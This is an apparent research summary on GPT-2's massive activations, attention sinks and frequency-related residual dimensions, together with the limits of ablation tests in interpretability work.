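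Ran-Milo and colleagues tested whether massive dimensions support the attention sink, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each that included reviews, mathematics problems and code. They found massive activations in dimensions 138, 378 and 447 at the first position and zeroed the key weights that read those dimensions. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.563 to 0.367, while zeroing the weights for three random dimensions left it at 0.563. The three massive dimensions therefore contribute to the sink, but about two-thirds of it remains without them. This may partly explain why zeroing GPT-2's massive activations hardly affects its perplexity.

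The team also showed that the sink depends on the token's position and not on which token is there. Replacing the first position embedding with the second reduced attention to the first token to 0.017, whereas removing the token's own embedding left it at 0.561. Ran-Milo and colleagues explicitly leave open what the model gains from the sink.

Another experiment used a model of this size, trained with learned vectors that replace the first token's residual vector after each block. Later tokens still attended strongly to the first token, even though its residual values stayed between −3 and 3. This is consistent with the larger models that have attention sinks without massive activations. The experiment provides little evidence about performance because the standard models trained for comparison became unstable, possibly due to a programming error.

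When training of the released GPT-2 resumed, the value in dimension 447 fell from 3,000 to about 1,000. Training had resumed without the optimizer's earlier running averages, which may have helped keep the value high, but this is only a guess. Restarting training with and without the saved averages would test it.

### Dimension 138 and token frequency

The evidence on dimension 138 comes mostly from GPT-2 small's weights. In the embedding table, its values tend to be higher for common tokens. The learned scale factors in front of many feed-forward blocks amplify it far more than they amplify most other dimensions. These observations led to the conjecture that GPT-2 starts from a rough prediction based on how common each token is, and that dimension 138 stores this prediction.

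The weights alone can't confirm this. At the input, the dimension reflects how common the current token is, which isn't the same as how common the next one will be. At the output, it could affect how common the next token is, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The length of the embedding vectors and their strongest common direction also reflect token frequency, so dimension 138 is unlikely to be the model's only source of this information.

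Ran-Milo and colleagues found that dimension 138 has very little position information in the embedding tables, yet becomes massive at the first position after the first feed-forward block processes the position embedding. The dimension seems to reflect frequency at ordinary tokens and position at the first one, so no single label would describe it, and ablating it at all tokens would mix the two roles.

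A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would leave the first token unchanged and replace the value of dimension 138 at later tokens, once with its mean and once with values from tokens of a different frequency. If the conjecture is right, the second replacement should shift the model's predictions towards common or rare words.

### Dimension 275 in a modified training run

Dimension 275 belongs to a different model, a modified GPT-2-scale network with 768 dimensions and no bias in its unembedding. After 600 training steps, this dimension had the largest average value just before the unembedding, followed by 573 and 360. If the final vector points entirely in the negative direction of dimension 275, the model predicts roughly the overall token frequencies.

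A combination of the three dimensions best matches the token frequencies. Fitting a single vector to these frequencies gave a loss of 7.73, close to the minimum of 7.66 and far below the 10.8 of a uniform guess. About half of the vector's magnitude was in dimension 275 and a quarter in each of the other two. Dimension 360 favors words that begin a document, such as a capitalized "The", while 275 favors commas and words from the middle of sentences.

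The run also suggests how this dimension acquired its role. At initialization, the token "the" happened to have the value −3.7 in dimension 275. Since "the" makes up 3.4 per cent of the training text, it pulled the dimension's average below zero. In the first step, the unembedding weights of tokens that often follow "the" became more negative in this dimension. In the second step, feed-forward blocks pushed 98 per cent of activations further in the same direction. Small models with two dimensions showed a similar effect when one dimension started with a large constant value.

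The measurements fit this explanation well, but they come from a single run. Changing the initial value for "the" and training again would show whether that value was the cause. If a different dimension then became the high-magnitude one, that would be good evidence for the proposed feedback loop.

The investigation goes further and describes dimension 275 as a signal of uncertainty, which neurons strengthen in ambiguous contexts and weaken in clear ones. This is an interpretation of the weights. If it is correct, the dimension's value should follow the entropy of the model's predictions, and fixing the value at its mean should make the model overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others. The model's top prediction might hardly change, so accuracy would be the wrong measure. No published study appears to have tested either hypothesis.

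### What the tests cannot show

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value from another prompt, preserves information that is constant across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts are in English, a dimension that marks English will appear constant in every test. Adding prompts in other languages, or computer code, can reveal such a dimension, but no sample covers everything a model can read.

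A dimension's function can also be too rare to show up in average scores. If removing a dimension raises the loss by 1 at one token in 1,000, the average loss rises by only 0.001, which would move LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 5.47 to about 5.48. Later layers may also compensate for an ablation, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair. For both reasons, finding no effect is weak evidence that a dimension has no function.

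These tests reveal little about features spread over many dimensions. If a feature is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, zeroing one of them removes 0.02 per cent of its squared strength, and zeroing the 100 largest removes about 2.4 per cent. The model could depend heavily on the feature without either ablation noticeably changing its output. If an ablation does harm the model's performance, it still doesn't identify the feature responsible, because one dimension contains small parts of thousands of features. To test a feature, researchers have to estimate its direction, for example from the difference in activations between two groups of prompts, and change the activations along that direction.
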